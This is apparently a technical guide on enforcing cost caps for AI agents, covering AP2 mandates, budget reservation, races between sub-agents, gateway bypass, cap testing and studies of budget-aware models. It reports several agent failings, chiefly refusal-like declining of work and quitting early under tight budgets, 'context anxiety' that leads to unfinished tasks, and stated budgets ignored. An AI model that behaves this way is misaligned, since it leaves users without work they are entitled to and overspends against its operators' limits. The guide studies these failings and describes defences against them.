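Agents that buy things for people need these limits in a form that shops and payment companies can check. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later handed its development to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, report that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital document that sets conditions for the agent's payments, and the agent signs a separate document for each purchase.

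AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set a maximum for each payment, a budget for all payments under it, and a limit on how often the agent may pay. The specification's examples use $100.50 per payment, a budget of $1,000, and one payment a month for up to 12 months. If a user combined all three, the agent could make nine payments of $100.50, but the tenth would fail because it would bring the total to $1,005.

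The budget is optional, and leaving it out can change what the user has agreed to. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 in total. If the user allows several payments and sets only a $1,000 maximum for each one, the agent could buy two $900 tickets separately. With a $1,000 budget as well, the second purchase would fail.

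Each budget also applies to only one mandate. A user who signs three mandates with $1,000 budgets has agreed to spend up to $3,000, and nothing in the mandates limits the total. Somebody also has to keep the running total. A company that processes payments for one shop won't know what the agent spent elsewhere, so the natural choice is the company that holds the user's payment details, because it checks every mandate before releasing them.

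The specification is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as the example. It defines the budget only as a number, with 1000.00 as the example. If one company reads the budget as dollars and another as cents, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 when they ran their tests, so there is no record yet of how well these limits work in practice. One of their security requirements is that an agent may reuse a mandate only while all its cumulative limits still hold. Farigate, which checks AP2 payments on behalf of agent platforms, records the budget and the limit on repeat payments in its evidence files but does not yet enforce either, though enforcement is on its roadmap.

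## Making a cap hold

A cap in a settings file has no effect until a program compares it with the agent's usage and stops the agent when it reaches the cap. Even then, the cap can fail if the program checks too late or if some of the usage bypasses the program.

### One call, step by step

The strictest method is *reservation*. Before each call, the harness sets aside the most the call could cost, and afterwards returns whatever the call didn't use. For example, if the support agent has a $2 cap and has spent $0.79, the harness can reserve at most $1.21 for its 20th call to Claude Fable 5.2.

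| Step | What the harness does | Free balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Adds up the highest possible cost: 43,000 input tokens at $8 per million and at most 4,000 output tokens at $40 per million, or $0.50 | $1.21 |
| Reserve or refuse | Refuses the call if the free balance is below $0.50, and otherwise subtracts $0.50 | $0.71 |
| Call | Sends the request with an output limit of 4,000 tokens | $0.71 |
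| Record | Reads the real use from the response: 41,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 500 of output, or $0.04 | $0.71 |
| Release | Returns the other $0.46 | $1.17 |

The harness can calculate a maximum cost only because it also limits the length of the answer. The provider stops the model at 4,000 tokens, so the output can't cost more than 16 cents. Near the end of a budget, the harness can lower that limit. *Concordat* reduces it to the number of tokens the agent has left.

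The input estimate assumes that nothing comes from the cache, because the cache may have expired. Anthropic charges more than the normal input price to write text to the cache, so a true maximum would use that higher price. The table uses the normal price to keep the figures simple.

If the connection drops during a call, the harness may have no record of what the call cost. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under enforced limits, returns the budget reserved for the call only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the whole reservation as spent. This wastes some of the budget, but returning the reservation could mean counting a call as free after the provider had charged for it.

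### Checking after the call

Many tools skip the estimate. They add up costs as responses arrive and refuse the next call once the total reaches the cap. The gateway in Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* works this way, and so do Anthropic's session budgets. The most that agents can spend under such a cap is

highest total = cap + number of calls under way × largest cost of one call

A single agent usually overshoots by very little. If the support agent always finds its history in the cache and writes 500 tokens per turn, it stops after 44 calls at $2.01. But if the cache expires just before the 44th call, when the agent has spent $1.96, that call costs $0.75 and the total is $2.71.

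Khan tested five common tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a two-cent cap. Three had only step limits. The other two, including the open-source gateway LiteLLM, added up the cost after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves budget before each call, never did.

The size of the overshoot depends on how much one call costs relative to the cap. One extra call would hardly matter under a $50 cap, but with a cap of about half a cent and Claude Haiku 4.5, the last call pushed spending to 168% of the cap in the two tools that counted cost. A five-round limit in CrewAI, an agent framework, allowed spending of nearly 14 times the cap.

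### When several agents spend at once

The overshoot can be much larger when sub-agents spend from a shared budget at the same time. If ten of them each see $1.00 left and make a $0.40 call, they spend $4.00.

With reservations, the first sub-agent takes $0.40 and leaves $0.60, and the second leaves $0.20. The harness refuses the other eight, so the total is $0.80. If the two calls cost less than their estimates, the released money may be enough for a third.

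The harness has to set aside the estimated cost before each call. Otherwise, all ten sub-agents could see that $0.40 is less than $1.00 and go ahead. The harness also has to compare the estimate with the balance and subtract it in one step, or two sub-agents could read the same balance before either subtracts anything. Programmers usually ensure this with a *lock*, which lets only one part of a program use the balance at a time. The harness should hold the lock only while it checks and updates the balance, because holding it for the whole call would force the sub-agents to work one after another.

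Some developers document this problem. The documentation for liter-llm, a library for calling language models, describes its "hard" limit as "best-effort" when many requests run at once, because the library records the cost only after each response.

Khan also tested the race directly by having three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the harness estimated it at 0.031 cents.

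| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Total cap | Calls made | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one counter, no lock | 0.06 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| one counter, with a lock and reservations | 0.06 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| an equal share each | 0.06 cents | 0 | nothing | 0 of 30 |
| an equal share each | 0.10 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

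The locked counter let only one call through, although two would have fit, because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, which exceeded the cap. When the smaller cap was split equally, each sub-agent had 0.02 cents, less than the estimate for a call, so none could start. The safe methods therefore blocked useful work when the cap was tight.

Khan set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the 30 trials are close to one trial repeated. They show that the lock works, but not how often the race occurs in real use. An unlocked counter also does no harm if the cap is large enough to cover all the calls at once.

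A locked counter written in a second programming language, Rust, gave the same result as the one in the table. Khan's library also uses Rust's rules so that a program in which two sub-agents spend the same budget won't compile. This protects teams that forget the lock, but only if they write their agents in Rust. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, as long as it used the same cost estimate. An operator with one agent and no sub-agents probably doesn't need a special library.

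The same race affects actions as well as model costs. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, sent 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the budget check and the transfer were separate steps, and exactly 50 went through with locks or reservations.

Peng and Wu also ran a scripted purchasing process, with no language model in it, on two existing tools. Under Omnigent's daily cost limit, as many as eight users ended over their limits. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept every user within the daily limit, because it checks and charges that budget in one step before the work begins. But it checked the team's budget and stock separately from the purchases, and this race left one team and one item past their limits in every run.

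Reservations also help when a person has to approve an action. Suppose the support desk allows $1,000 of refunds in any 24 hours and has paid out $900. The agent asks a manager to approve an $80 refund, and while the manager decides, other runs pay out $60. If the harness carries out the approved refund without checking the total again, the total reaches $1,040. If it does check again, it has to refuse a refund that the manager has just approved. If it reserves the $80 when it sends the request to the manager, only $20 is left for other refunds, so it refuses the later ones instead. In Peng and Wu's test, where competing requests arrived during the wait, checking again invalidated every pending approval and reserving invalidated none. The reservation should expire, so that a forgotten request doesn't hold the money indefinitely.

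### What reserving costs

A harness that reserves each call's maximum cost stops before the budget is fully spent. Under the $2 cap, the support agent would make 31 calls and spend $1.34. The harness would refuse the 32nd call because it could cost up to $0.70, and only $0.66 would be left. If the harness checked spending after each call instead, the same agent would make 44 calls.

If the records show that good runs cost up to $1.96, a $2 cap with reservations would end many of them early. A run of 43 calls that costs $1.96 in total needs a cap of about $2.78 to leave room for the reservation before the last call.

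Most of this gap comes from the assumption about caching. For the 44th call, the harness reserves $0.89 if it assumes an empty cache and $0.19 if it assumes a full one. The lower figure lets the agent use nearly all of its budget, but if the cache has expired, the estimate could be about 70 cents too low. That risk is probably acceptable for the support desk, since the overshoot is small and rare. An operator with hundreds of parallel agents should be more careful, because a long pause or a change to the tools could empty all their caches at once.

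Khan's cautious estimator reserved 4 to 6 times the real cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the real cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very large reservations relative to their cost. In a trial with a five-cent cap and 40 small tasks, the harness completed 22 tasks and refused 18. It stopped after spending 4.04 cents, leaving nearly a fifth of the budget unused.

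Better estimators have their own drawbacks. An estimator that learns from earlier calls reduced the median to 2.1 times the real cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first reduced it to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Over a 100-turn run, that adds roughly one and a half to three minutes, which would be fine for an overnight job but annoying for a customer waiting in a chat window.

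A harness can also reserve the same amount for every call. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes a gateway that reserves 10 cents per request by default and corrects the figure afterwards. That is more than enough for a routine support ticket, but an operator with long runs would have to raise the default because it is far too little for the 44th call with an expired cache.

Large reservations also limit how many agents can work at the same time. If the support desk's runs share $5 and each call reserves $0.50, at most ten calls can run at once, although ten typical calls cost only about 40 cents. The operator can lower the output limit to make each reservation smaller.

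### Costs that the estimate misses

A reservation protects the budget only if the estimate is a true maximum. The estimate is least reliable for hidden reasoning, which some models generate before they answer. The provider bills for those tokens even if it doesn't return them. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and warns that, for some models, the output limit in the request doesn't cover them.

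Suppose the support agent used such a model at Fable 5.2's prices. With 50 reasoning tokens for each of the 500 tokens in its answer, the 20th call would cost about $1.04, roughly twice the $0.50 the harness had reserved.

Providers usually offer a separate setting for how much a model may reason. Khan recommends using it as the main limit on each call and adding an allowance for reasoning to every reservation. The allowance needs testing, because some first guesses were wrong by a factor of ten. The operator should check whether each model's output limit includes reasoning tokens, because if it does, the original estimate is still a maximum.

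The harness also relies on the provider to report how many tokens each call used. Khan found four bug reports about missing or wrong counts in Pydantic AI, an agent toolkit, and simulated the effect on a two-cent cap. When the reported use was half the real use, two thirds of the sessions went over the cap, and the average overshoot was 14%. When the reported use was a fifth of the real use, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the count with the real bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%. But this works only if billing data arrives within minutes, and cloud billing data often takes hours.

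### Docker's budgets and Anthropic's spending cap

Two existing products show how much the details of the counter matter.

Docker checks its budgets only between turns, so a run can exceed its limit by whatever the current turn uses. The documentation therefore advises operators to set the limit slightly below their true maximum. When a budget stops a run, a message names the setting and gives the amount used and the limit. In Docker's example, the run used $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget.

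Model calls that summarize an old conversation also count toward the budget, and once the budget runs out, Docker skips any summary that would need a model call. The budget resets when the server restarts, and it doesn't cover models with no listed price or agents that Docker runs through another company's harness.

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, has a spending cap called `max_budget_usd` that includes spending by sub-agents. When the total reaches the cap, the SDK starts no new sub-agents and stops any still running in the background. Older versions don't do this, so developers have to check which version is installed.

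The dollar figures are the kit's estimates, and Anthropic tells developers not to use them to bill customers or trigger financial decisions. They are good enough for stopping a runaway agent, where an error of a few percent is harmless. A company that has promised never to spend more than a fixed sum also needs a limit based on the real bill.

The resets are a bigger problem. The cap covers only what the current call to the kit spends, so when a program resumes an earlier conversation, the money already spent on it doesn't count. If the support desk sets the cap at $2 and resumes the conversation each time the customer replies, it could spend almost $10 on one ticket over five calls without reaching the cap. A `/clear` command, which empties the conversation, also resets the budget.

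The developer can fix this outside the kit. In recent versions, the kit's reported total does include earlier spending on a resumed conversation, so the support desk's program can check that total and refuse to resume a ticket that has already cost too much. The program should also save the total after every call, because the kit may report zero after a crash.

### Where to put the check

The harness is the most obvious place to count spending, but a company can also count it at a gateway that all its programs call, at the model provider, or in the billing account.

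| Place | What it covers | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | every model call and tool call in a run, before it happens | spending by other programs, and by tools that call paid services themselves | the developers, and anyone else who can change its settings |
| Gateway | all requests sent through it, from any harness to any provider | requests sent straight to a provider | the gateway's administrators |
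| Provider | all use of that provider's models, at the prices it really charges | other providers, and which run caused the cost | the owners of the provider account |
| Account | the whole bill, including rented machines and storage | recent spending, because billing data arrives late | whoever controls billing |

Of the four, only the harness can normally monitor the whole run. It can stop a run after 20 refunds as easily as after $2 of spending, and it can track which sub-agent spent the money. But its cap depends on every team remembering to set it.

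A gateway removes that dependence if it alone holds the provider's key and each program gets a key that works only at the gateway. If an agent's machine also holds the provider's key, the agent can call the provider directly, and the gateway won't count those calls.

According to *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the LiteLLM gateway doesn't apply a person's own budget to a key that belongs to a team. Someone with a personal limit of $50 could spend far more through a team key unless the administrator also sets a limit for each team member. A limit on the whole gateway needs a database. Without one, LiteLLM logs a warning at startup but continues to serve requests after spending passes the limit. Engineers call this *failing open*. A cap that protects the company from a large loss should *fail closed*, meaning the gateway refuses requests when it can't read the spending total.

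A gateway also doesn't automatically link requests from the same run. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* explains that its per-session caps require the harness to send a session identifier with each request. If the harness sends a new identifier each time, every request starts with a fresh budget.

Khan considers limits at the provider stronger than anything in the customer's software, because no mistake in that software can bypass them. But the provider can't give each agent in a run its own budget, and it can't cap the total across two providers. Providers' monthly limits are also too slow or too high to stop one bad run. The account limit is even slower, but it may be the only one that covers a server an agent left running.

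These limits work best together. The support desk could enforce $3 per run in the harness and $500 per night at the gateway, with a monthly limit at the provider in case both fail. If a developer releases a harness without its cap, the gateway still stops the night's spending at about $500.

People will sometimes have good reason to raise a limit, so the rules should specify who may do it. LiteLLM lets a team's administrator reset the recorded spending of other members, but only an administrator of the whole gateway can reset the team administrator's own. The agent must not be able to change the counter, the prices or the limit, or it could get around the cap.

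### Testing a cap before relying on it

The simplest test of a cap is to set a tiny limit and try to exceed it. LiteLLM's documentation suggests a budget of a ten-millionth of a dollar. The gateway should accept the first request and refuse the second. This result shows that the gateway counts spending and that it checks the limit after the call.

A more thorough test needs a stand-in for the model, a small program that always requests another tool call and reports a fixed number of tokens. It costs nothing to run and never finishes by itself, so only the cap can end the run. The support desk could use it for most of these tests:

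| Test | What should happen | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Let one agent loop under a 10-cent cap | the run stops within one call of 10 cents | nothing connects the cap to the calls |
| Start ten agents with $1.00 left, each making a 40-cent call | two calls go through | a race between agents |
| Restart the server and resume the conversation | the count continues | a counter that resets |
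| Use a model with no listed price | the harness refuses, or counts a cautious price | calls that count as free |
| Cut the connection halfway through an answer | the count still goes up | missing token reports |
| Disconnect the gateway's database | the gateway refuses requests | a cap that fails open |
| Call the provider directly from the agent's machine | the call fails | a way around the gateway |

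The operator should record the overshoot in each test and set the cap at the largest loss the company can bear minus the largest overshoot. If ten agents can exceed a $500 cap by $30, and the company can't lose more than $500, the cap should be $470.

A stand-in can't show whether the harness's prices are right. To check them, the operator has to run the real agent for a day on a separate key and compare the harness's total with the provider's bill. A limit set at the provider also needs a test with real requests. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes setting a $1 limit on a test project and receiving a warning email, but requests continued to succeed. The customer's company had relied on such limits for dozens of projects.

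The operator should repeat the tests after every upgrade. The release notes for LiteLLM gateway v1.84.4 describe a fault in the job that resets budgets at the end of each period. The fault briefly left budgets unenforced for keys created in the web interface. An early version of *Concordat* had a similar fault, in which its agents kept running after their dollar budget reached zero.

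## Telling the model its budget

A hard limit stops an agent whether or not the model knows about it, but the model can only plan around a limit it knows. The harness can put the budget in the instructions and add the remaining amount to every tool result, which uses a few tokens per turn. Operators do this to keep the agent within its budget and to get more done with the same money. There is fairly good evidence that it helps the agent get more done, but the evidence that it keeps the agent within its budget is poor.

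### Whether models keep to a budget they have been given

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents a fixed budget to spend on paid tools. They used StableToolBench, a set of 765 tasks in which an agent answers questions by calling online data services. For each task they retrieved 20 relevant tools, gave each a random price between 5 and 50 credits per call, and allowed the agent to spend 50 credits. The average price was about 27.5 credits, so the budget covered roughly two calls.

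The experiments used two small OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano. Only GPT-5 nano reasons at length before it acts. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

| What controlled spending | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, and the model had no prices | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
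| the model had the prices, the budget and a running total | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| a search method that drops unaffordable calls | 0% | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% |
| the planning check that Liu, Tian and colleagues designed | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Telling the models their budget helped a great deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about one task in three and GPT-5 nano on one in eight. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 43.4 credits per task, under the 50-credit budget, so an operator who looked only at average spending would have seen no problem.

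In one recorded run, the model had every relevant number and still overspent. The user asked for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent spent 38 of its 50 credits on the cash flow data. It then wrote that it would use the remaining 12 to fetch the balance sheet, and called a tool that cost 23. The total came to 61, and the agent admitted in its answer that it had gone over budget.

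### Checking the plan before the money is spent

The planning check, which Liu, Tian and colleagues call INTENT, runs outside the model. When the agent proposes a paid call, the software simulates the rest of the agent's plan, using a small model trained to imitate the tools' replies. It then estimates what the plan will cost, including failed attempts. If each attempt at a call has the same chance of returning what the agent needs, then

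expected cost of a call = price / chance of success

If a call costs 10 credits and works half the time, getting it to succeed should cost 20 credits on average. The software adds up these expected costs over the whole plan and multiplies the total by 0.5, because the estimate is pessimistic in ignoring what the agent learns from failed attempts. It allows the call only if both the reduced total and the price of the call itself fit within the remaining budget.

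In the Google example, the agent proposed the same 38-credit call. The software estimated the call's chance of success at 35%, so the expected cost was about 109 credits. The income statement added about 11, for a total of 120. Half of that was more than 50, so the software blocked the call and returned the planned calls with their prices and chances of success. The agent switched to a 7-credit tool, which the software also blocked because its chance of success was 2%. The software allowed a third tool, which cost 9 credits. The agent then bought the income statement for 11 and the balance sheet for 23, and finished at 43 credits.

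Compared with telling the model its budget, INTENT roughly doubled the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 mini solved and raised GPT-5 nano's share by more than half. It also used about three times as many tokens, which the 50-credit budget didn't include. The method makes sense when the tools are expensive compared with the model, as with financial data or satellite images. It could cost more than it saves for a support agent whose searches are nearly free and whose bill is mostly tokens.

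Simpler versions did almost as well. When the software checked only the next call and didn't simulate the rest of the plan, GPT-4.1 mini solved 60.2% of tasks, compared with 63.8% for the full version. When the software used each tool's past success rate instead of a trained predictor, the model solved 62.7%. Liu, Tian and colleagues didn't test the two simplifications together. Still, an operator who has a price list and a log of which calls returned something useful could probably get much of the benefit with a few lines of code.

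The prices in this test were random, so an expensive tool was no more likely to be good than a cheap one. Real prices partly reflect quality, so models may do better with them. The two models tested are also small and now old.

### Staying under budget by giving up

Larger and newer models also break stated budgets. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price and the agent knows its budget. A simple search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broad web search 70 and a call to a "deep research" tool 260. In 72 of the tasks, a cheap search and a quick read are enough to find the answer, but a Claude Sonnet model broke the budget on 74% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%.

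GPT-5.4 spent much less, but mostly because it stopped early or answered from memory. Another 115 tasks could be solved only with the deep research tool, which took about 322 units, including the searches before it. Wu, Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on these tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. It used the tool in none of the 115 runs at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the highest. It made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of runs.

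This makes average spending a misleading measure of how well a model handles a budget. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of 97 units per task and the Sonnet model 207. But GPT-5.4 succeeded within budget on only 3.9% of tasks and the Sonnet model on 24.0%, so GPT-5.4 spent about 2,490 units per success and the Sonnet model about 860.

The models did respond to the budget, though not usefully. These are the average amounts they spent on the 72 easy tasks:

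| Stated budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

All three agents spent more when they had larger budgets, even on tasks where the cheap evidence was enough at every budget. Gemini used the deep research tool on 1.4% of these tasks at the two lower budgets and on 19.4% at the highest. Telling an agent that it has a generous budget may therefore raise the cost of easy tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overspending on easy tasks is too large to be chance.

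### Whether agents work better when they know the budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer hard research questions with a web search tool and a tool that opens pages. A plain agent hardly benefited from a larger allowance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 10.3% of questions correctly when it could use each tool 10 times, and 12.6% when the limit was 100. At the higher limit it ran only about 14 searches on average, because it stopped as soon as it had a plausible answer or got stuck.

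With Budget Tracker, the harness adds a line to the prompt after every tool result, giving the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The prompt also includes instructions for how to behave at each budget level. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should try three to five different searches at once and open two or three pages. Between 30% and 70%, it should use two or three narrower searches. Between 10% and 30%, it should make one precise search or open one page, and below 10% it should avoid the tool that is nearly used up.

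| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| plain | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| plain | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| with the tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

The agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls did as well as the plain agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31.3% less. It cost about 31% more than the plain agent with the same limit because it used more of its allowance. Adding the tracker was still a less expensive way to improve accuracy, at about 64 cents per extra correct answer, compared with about $2 for raising the plain agent's limit from 10 to 100. However, the differences in accuracy are small, and the plain agent's accuracy with 100 calls varied by about 1.2 percentage points between repeated runs.

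Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS. The agent first separates the clues in a question into those that can produce candidate answers and those that are only useful for checking them. It keeps a checklist of steps and the calls each one used, and leaves failed steps on the list so that it won't repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks that answer against each part of the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the agent accepts the answer, continues on the same path or starts a new one with a short summary of what went wrong. When a budget runs out, a model picks the best of the accepted answers.

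With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 24.6%. Per question, it used about 87 searches and 14 page visits and cost about $1.10, eleven times as much as the plain agent. Each extra correct answer cost more than $8, which could be cheap for a lawyer's research question but far too expensive for a support ticket. BATS can also stop at its first accepted answer, but this lowered its accuracy to 18.7% in a separate test.

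The models in these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried the tracker on customer-service conversations and, with the newer Gemini 3 Flash, on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Work | Model | Calls allowed | Success without the tracker | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
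| customer service | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| software repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| software repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker helped most where the limit was tightest. On the repair tasks with a 50-call limit, the agent without the tracker used 46 calls on average, so the limit must have cut off many runs before they produced a fix. The agent with the tracker used the same number of calls and cost about the same, but solved 50% more tasks.

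In the repair test, the model, the harness and the cap were the same with and without the tracker, and the tracker alone added almost 19 points. This suggests that a reminder also explains much of the difference between Gao and Peng's turn cap, which prevented few successes, and Yang and colleagues' cap, which came without warning and prevented many.

It is less clear which part of the tracker improves results. In the customer-service test, the plain agent made about 6.6 calls on average and had identical results with 30 and 50 calls allowed, so neither limit restricted it. The tracker still improved success at both limits. Perhaps the instructions to use resources carefully help even when resources aren't short, or perhaps some of the difference is noise, since there were only 114 tasks. An operator who copies only the count of remaining calls, without the instructions, shouldn't expect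 the same gains.

Some kinds of budget control don't help every agent. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested a method that decides how to use each part of a budget of tool calls and tokens, on four sets of questions with three models. The benefit was uneven, and a larger budget didn't always give better results. The method also couldn't correct an answer when the agent had searched in the wrong place.

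### Training a model to use a budget

A developer can train a model to follow a stated budget better. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* with two small open models, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The agents carried out requests in simulated apps, and the harness showed them their total and remaining budget on every turn.

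Before this training, the models used the information badly. With 36 steps allowed, the larger model finished 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs.

Lamb and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each practice run and adjusts the model toward runs with high scores. Ordinary training gives 1 point for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, whatever the run cost. It made the models better at the tasks, but they still often went over budget. So Lamb and colleagues tried several ways of making the score depend on the budget:

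| Score for a run that goes over budget | Average gap to the best method, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| no score, because the program stops the run at the limit | 7.6 |
| −1, even if the run solves the task | 6.0 |
| 0, even if the run solves the task | 3.3 |
| a penalty that depends on how often and how far runs go over | 2.9 |

The gap is in the share of tasks solved within budget. Stopping practice runs at the limit was the worst of these, even though that is what happens in real use. A run that continues past its limit and scores nothing gives training an example of what not to do, and stopping the run removes that example. The −1 score, which the developers of Kimi K3 also used, generally produced the models that kept to their budgets most reliably. But it rates a failure within budget above a success one step over budget, and Lamb and colleagues suspect that this makes the agent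 too cautious near the limit.

Training with budgets also led the agents to combine more calls in each step. All the models were instructed to combine several calls to the apps in one step, but the model with ordinary training made only about one. The models trained with budgets made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. This would suit the support desk, because an agent that fetches the account record and the help article in the same turn resends its history one less time.

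The training carried over to budgets the models hadn't practised with and to a different set of tasks, but no method made the models keep to every budget. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of limit, so they didn't test whether an agent that manages steps well would manage tokens equally well.

### How Anthropic's task budgets work

Anthropic's task budgets do roughly what the tracker does, but inside the provider's own service. The developer sets a token budget in the request, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain. The marker updates as the model writes and reads tool results. The response to the harness doesn't include the remaining budget, so a developer who wants to track token use has to add it up separately.

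The count includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text, each counted once. In the example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer asks for a security review of some code and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens.

| Turn | New text in this turn | Tokens counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reasoning and a first tool call, 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | tool result, 2,800; reasoning and a second tool call, 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
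| 3 | tool result, 1,200; final report, 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The run uses 19,000 tokens of its budget but is billed for nearly 36,000. The harness resends the history each time, sending about 20,800 input tokens in total, and the model writes 15,000 output tokens.

Anthropic returns an error for any task budget under 20,000 tokens. A routine six-turn support ticket uses about 13,000, so a task budget can't make the desk's routine tickets cheaper and could help only with long ones.

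Anthropic suggests first setting the budget at the 99th percentile of usage in runs without one. Nearly every task fits within that limit, so the developer can see how the countdown itself changes the model's behavior before tightening the budget.

A budget that is clearly too small can cause what Anthropic describes as refusal-like behavior. If the model has 20,000 tokens for a coding job that should take hours, it may decline the job, do a much smaller version of it or stop early with a partial result. The model may not mention the budget when it refuses, so the cause is easy to miss. A developer who sees unexpected refusals after setting a budget should raise it before changing anything else.

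The developer can also make the countdown too short by accident. A request can include the remaining budget, which is useful after compaction because the servers no longer have the earlier history to count. If the harness sends that figure and also resends the full history, the same tokens are counted twice. Suppose the support agent has used 80,000 tokens of a 190,000-token budget. The harness sends 110,000 as the remainder, the servers subtract the 80,000 again, and the model may see only about 30,000 and start wrapping up with more than half its budget unused. Changing the figure on every request also breaks the prompt cache, so Anthropic recommends setting the budget once and not changing it.

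For a firm ceiling, Anthropic tells developers to combine the task budget with `max_tokens`, which cuts off the model's output. But `max_tokens` limits only one request, and a run can contain a hundred. A high `max_tokens` is also a problem for a harness that reserves the worst-case cost before each call. Anthropic recommends at least 64,000 at the two highest settings for how thoroughly the model works. At Fable 5.2's prices, the harness would have to set aside $2.56 per call for output alone, so an agent with a $2 cap couldn't make any calls.

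The documentation lists task budgets as a test feature for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Task budgets don't work in Claude Code.

### Agents that rush

A model can also react to a limit that nobody meant as a budget. Every model has a maximum prompt length, its context window, and some models change their behavior as the prompt approaches it. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, which makes coding agents, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin to summarize its work and make quicker decisions near the limit in order to finish. Cognition's researchers called this "context anxiety". They had seen the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished because it judged that space was running out, even when there was plenty left.

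Anthropic found the same behavior in its own tests. Compaction wasn't enough to prevent it, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic instead had the harness clear the history completely and start a new agent with a written handover of the work so far and the next steps. It later tried the same harness on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode as an example of how a harness can contain assumptions that go out of date as models improve.

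The model rushed because of its own estimate of its remaining space, which could be wrong. An accurate countdown should help with that, but if the budget is tight, the model could still rush even when the count is right. At the support desk, this would show up as shorter replies, fewer searches and more tickets handed to people while much of the budget was still unused. One model may rush and its successor may not, so the desk has to check for this again whenever it changes models.

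### The agent's own limit and the enforced one

A model that keeps track of its budget can choose the tool that uses less of it, combine calls, skip the least useful part of a task and save enough to write up what it has found. A limit enforced by the harness can't do this, because it blocks the next call however important that call is. If the limit stops the support agent after 60 turns of searching the customer's logs, the customer gets no reply unless the agent has already written one.

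The agent can also stop a hopeless task before reaching the limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked the model after each turn whether it could still finish within budget. Stopping a run when the model judged the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

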